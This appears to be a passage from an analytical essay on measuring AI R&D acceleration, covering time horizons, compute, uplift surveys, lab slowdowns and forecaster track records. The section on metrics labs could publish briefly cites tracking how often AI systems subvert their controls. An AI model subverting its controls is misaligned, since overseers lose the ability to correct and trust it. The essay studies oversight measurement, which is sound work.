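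| 50% time horizon | Doubles in 2 months or less | Takes 8 months or more to double | Too few long tasks, wrong human times | A year, with many tasks far above 16 hours |
| Capability per unit of compute | Index gains more a year while compute still grows fivefold | Index gains less a year while compute still grows fivefold | Wrong compute estimates, longer answers | Two model generations with known compute |
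| Algorithmic efficiency | Improves 36x a year or more | Improves 2.4x a year or less | Catch-up, gains that depend on scale | About 4 years, less with retrained recipes |
| Uplift in value | Grows more than 2.25-fold a year | Stops growing while benchmark scores rise | People misjudge their own productivity | Two surveys of the same people, a year apart |
| Pace inside one laboratory | Two years of progress in one (Anthropic), or 5 times trend for 3 months (Anterola and colleagues) | Falls back to half the baseline pace | Catching up with rivals, nearly saturated tests | A year for a doubling, 3 months for a fivefold rise |
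| Optimisation records | Most start to improve faster | Most stay flat for two more years | Secret methods, changing numbers of contestants | 1 to 2 years |

These waiting times will grow if measurements get worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update on public models, reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. If the error in the opening example were 10 points instead of 5, the probabilities after a gain of 24 would be 55% for a steady pace, 34% for a doubling and 11% for a halving, so the same reading would no longer come close to ruling out a slowdown.

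### Hard cases

#### A one-time jump

An analyst who suspects a one-time jump can measure progress from that point onward. If a new model scores 8 points above trend, the analyst can use that score as the starting point and check whether later models gain 15 points a year or 30. This keeps the jump that prompted the investigation out of the estimated pace. The estimate may be slightly too low, because if the starting score was high partly by luck, later gains will look smaller.

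In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez argues that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started Anthropic's speedup but cannot explain why it has lasted. This is more convincing for a breakthrough than for hiring, because a larger staff could sustain a faster pace for years, until harder problems offset the extra effort. Staff numbers over time would be a better way to distinguish the effect of hiring from that of AI than the length of the speedup.

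#### Slowdowns that laboratories choose

Laboratories sometimes slowed down on purpose in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown.

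If an index gains 15 points a year, a two-week pause reduces that year's gain by only about 0.6 points, too little to detect. Delayed releases have a much larger effect. If developers hold models back six months longer at the end of a year than at the start, the public index gains only 7.5 points, even if the best internal models gain 15. The forecaster in the opening example would think progress had slowed by half. If developers then drop the extra delay, the index gains 22.5 points the next year, and progress seems to triple in speed.

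A company could also avoid crossing a threshold by delaying a release. On Anterola and colleagues' baseline, a gain of 30 points in 134 days is just enough for Anthropic to reach the fivefold threshold. If Anthropic released the model 134 days later, the ratio would fall to 2.5. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to date each model from when it became available inside the company, and they suggest external audits if companies delay releases to stay below the threshold.

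Internal dates correct for late releases but not for paused training. To interpret a pause, an observer needs to know how much compute and staff time the laboratory was still using to improve its models. Smaller gains despite full effort would support the view that progress is slowing, but if the chips were idle or used for safety research, smaller gains would be no evidence that progress had become harder.

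#### Faster progress only on tasks that are easy to check

METR limited its estimate for Anthropic to well-specified tasks. If such tasks make up 80% of an index, and progress on them doubles in speed while the pace of progress on everything else stays the same, the index rises 1.8 times as fast, which looks like a broad acceleration. A separate index for work that experts have to judge would show whether the speedup extends beyond well-specified tasks, but researchers would need to choose its tasks before seeing the results.

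*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that current benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as coming up with ideas and deciding which to pursue.

Acceleration in a narrow area such as coding could still matter. Todd gives extra weight to coding by AI agents because he thinks it is especially important for starting a feedback loop. He also reports a common view that an AI system able to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader of his essay objected that junior programmers who can finish a feature in a few weeks do not automatically become able to direct a large project for years. If the reader is right, coding scores could keep accelerating while the need for people to choose the research still limited progress.

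#### Faster research and slower compute growth

In the first section's table, the index gained about 15 points a year both when the starting trend continued and when compute stopped growing but efficiency improved twice as fast. With an error of 5 points, no single year's index reading could distinguish the two cases. A chip count or an estimate of training compute easily could, because compute grows fivefold a year in the first case and not at all in the second.

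An observer who found that compute had stopped growing while the index kept its pace should therefore raise their estimate of research speed, even though overall progress had not accelerated. Slowing compute growth can offset faster research in this way only until compute growth reaches zero. If compute then stayed flat and efficiency progress became three times as fast as on the starting trend, the index would gain about 23 points a year, and the acceleration would begin to show.

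### Measurements that laboratories could publish

Most of these hard cases turn on data that only the laboratories have. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed a set of metrics for companies, governments and independent groups to track. Some concern the human oversight of AI research, such as how often companies use AI for high-stakes decisions and how often AI systems subvert their controls. Others could help explain a change in pace:

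- The number of researchers would help to separate the effect of AI from the effect of hiring.
- The distribution of compute between uses would show whether experiments were short of chips, or whether a laboratory had chosen to slow down.
- The capital share of research spending should rise if AI replaces human labour. It would also rise if chips became more expensive.
- Records of researchers' time would show which parts of the work AI had taken over.

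The time records would have been more useful if companies had started them earlier. Kwa's estimate of uplift at Anthropic depends mainly on how much time researchers spent coding before they had AI tools, and nobody can measure that now. Records that start today could still show where people's time goes as automation spreads.

Chan and colleagues recommend using several metrics together because none tracks automation perfectly. Companies could share the sensitive ones only with auditors or governments, which might publish industry-wide totals. Independent groups can already roughly estimate compute use and staff numbers from public sources.

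Anthropic has begun to publish similar figures. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. By August 2026, AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of Anthropic's AI research and development. That share has little room left to rise, so it will soon be as uninformative as a saturated benchmark. The first areas of work to reach AL5 would be a more useful sign, since none had done so by then.

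Anthropic also reported that about 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform, and that safety work used about 6% of its research compute during one week in July. The number of agents is weak evidence about pace because it doesn't show how much useful work they finish. The safety share could help identify a deliberate slowdown if Anthropic published it regularly, since moving compute from capabilities to safety would raise it. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky.

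### How earlier attempts have fared

In 2025, Steve Newman published a list of indicators for judging how soon artificial general intelligence might arrive, which he thought would take further breakthroughs. In response, one reader asked about a case in which AI made a laboratory's researchers as productive as if they worked ten times as fast. The reader gave this about a 20% chance by January 2027 and suspected that it would barely change Newman's forecast. A sceptic expected the productivity gain to be closer to a doubling.

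The answer still depends on how one measures productivity. Anthropic's employees reported a twelvefold gain in informal polls in October 2026, but Kwa's central estimate for earlier that year was only about 2.5-fold. The exchange also exposed a weakness in looking mainly for breakthroughs, because ordinary engineering can speed up research a great deal without one.

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (August 2025) used a more precise test. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people with experience in AI or AI forecasting, and 10 "superforecasters" with strong records on other subjects, how likely a threefold acceleration was. This meant that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probabilities were 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters.

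METR then asked how certain evaluation results would change these forecasts. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median would hardly change, at 20.5%, while the superforecasters' would rise to 18%, increasing their odds by a factor of about 2.5. Neither group thought it would be very informative if AI beat people on the day-long tasks of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, because many already expected AI to saturate it by 2027. Both groups were small, and METR warns that participants may have understood the questions differently.

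The deadline is two years away, but a rough conversion suggests that the threshold is closer than the forecasters thought. The public index gained about 8 points a year before April 2024. If that pace is typical of the whole baseline, a threefold acceleration means about 48 points in two years. At 15 points a year, the public index would gain 30, but Anthropic's models would gain about 59 if they kept up the pace METR estimated. That makes the 8% forecast look low, although one company's index is a poor substitute for METR's measure, which uses a panel of experts to compare the economic value of models.

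Todd's May 2026 review is the easiest to check because he listed five indicators to watch over the next three months. He thought an 80% time horizon of about six hours for Mythos would mean six months of progress in two. METR measured about three hours, half that figure but three times the one hour he gave for Claude Opus 4.6. He also asked whether the next one or two big releases would be above trend on the ECI. The public record rose at its usual pace until June, and by 2 August no newer model had beaten it.

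Todd also listed better estimates of uplift. New estimates appeared, but they still varied too much to be conclusive. The other two indicators, Anthropic's revenue and the rental price of compute, depend heavily on demand for AI products. Todd suggested that the recent rise in compute prices might be a temporary effect of demand for Anthropic's coding tools.

By August the public data gave little support for a further acceleration, but METR's November assessment suggested there had been one. Todd had thought Mythos was most likely a fluke, a company catching up with its rivals, or the result of an unusually large training run, but METR attributed most of the speedup by October to AI. The next models were the right test, but the ones that changed METR's estimate were unreleased, and the last of them finished training after Todd's three months had ended.
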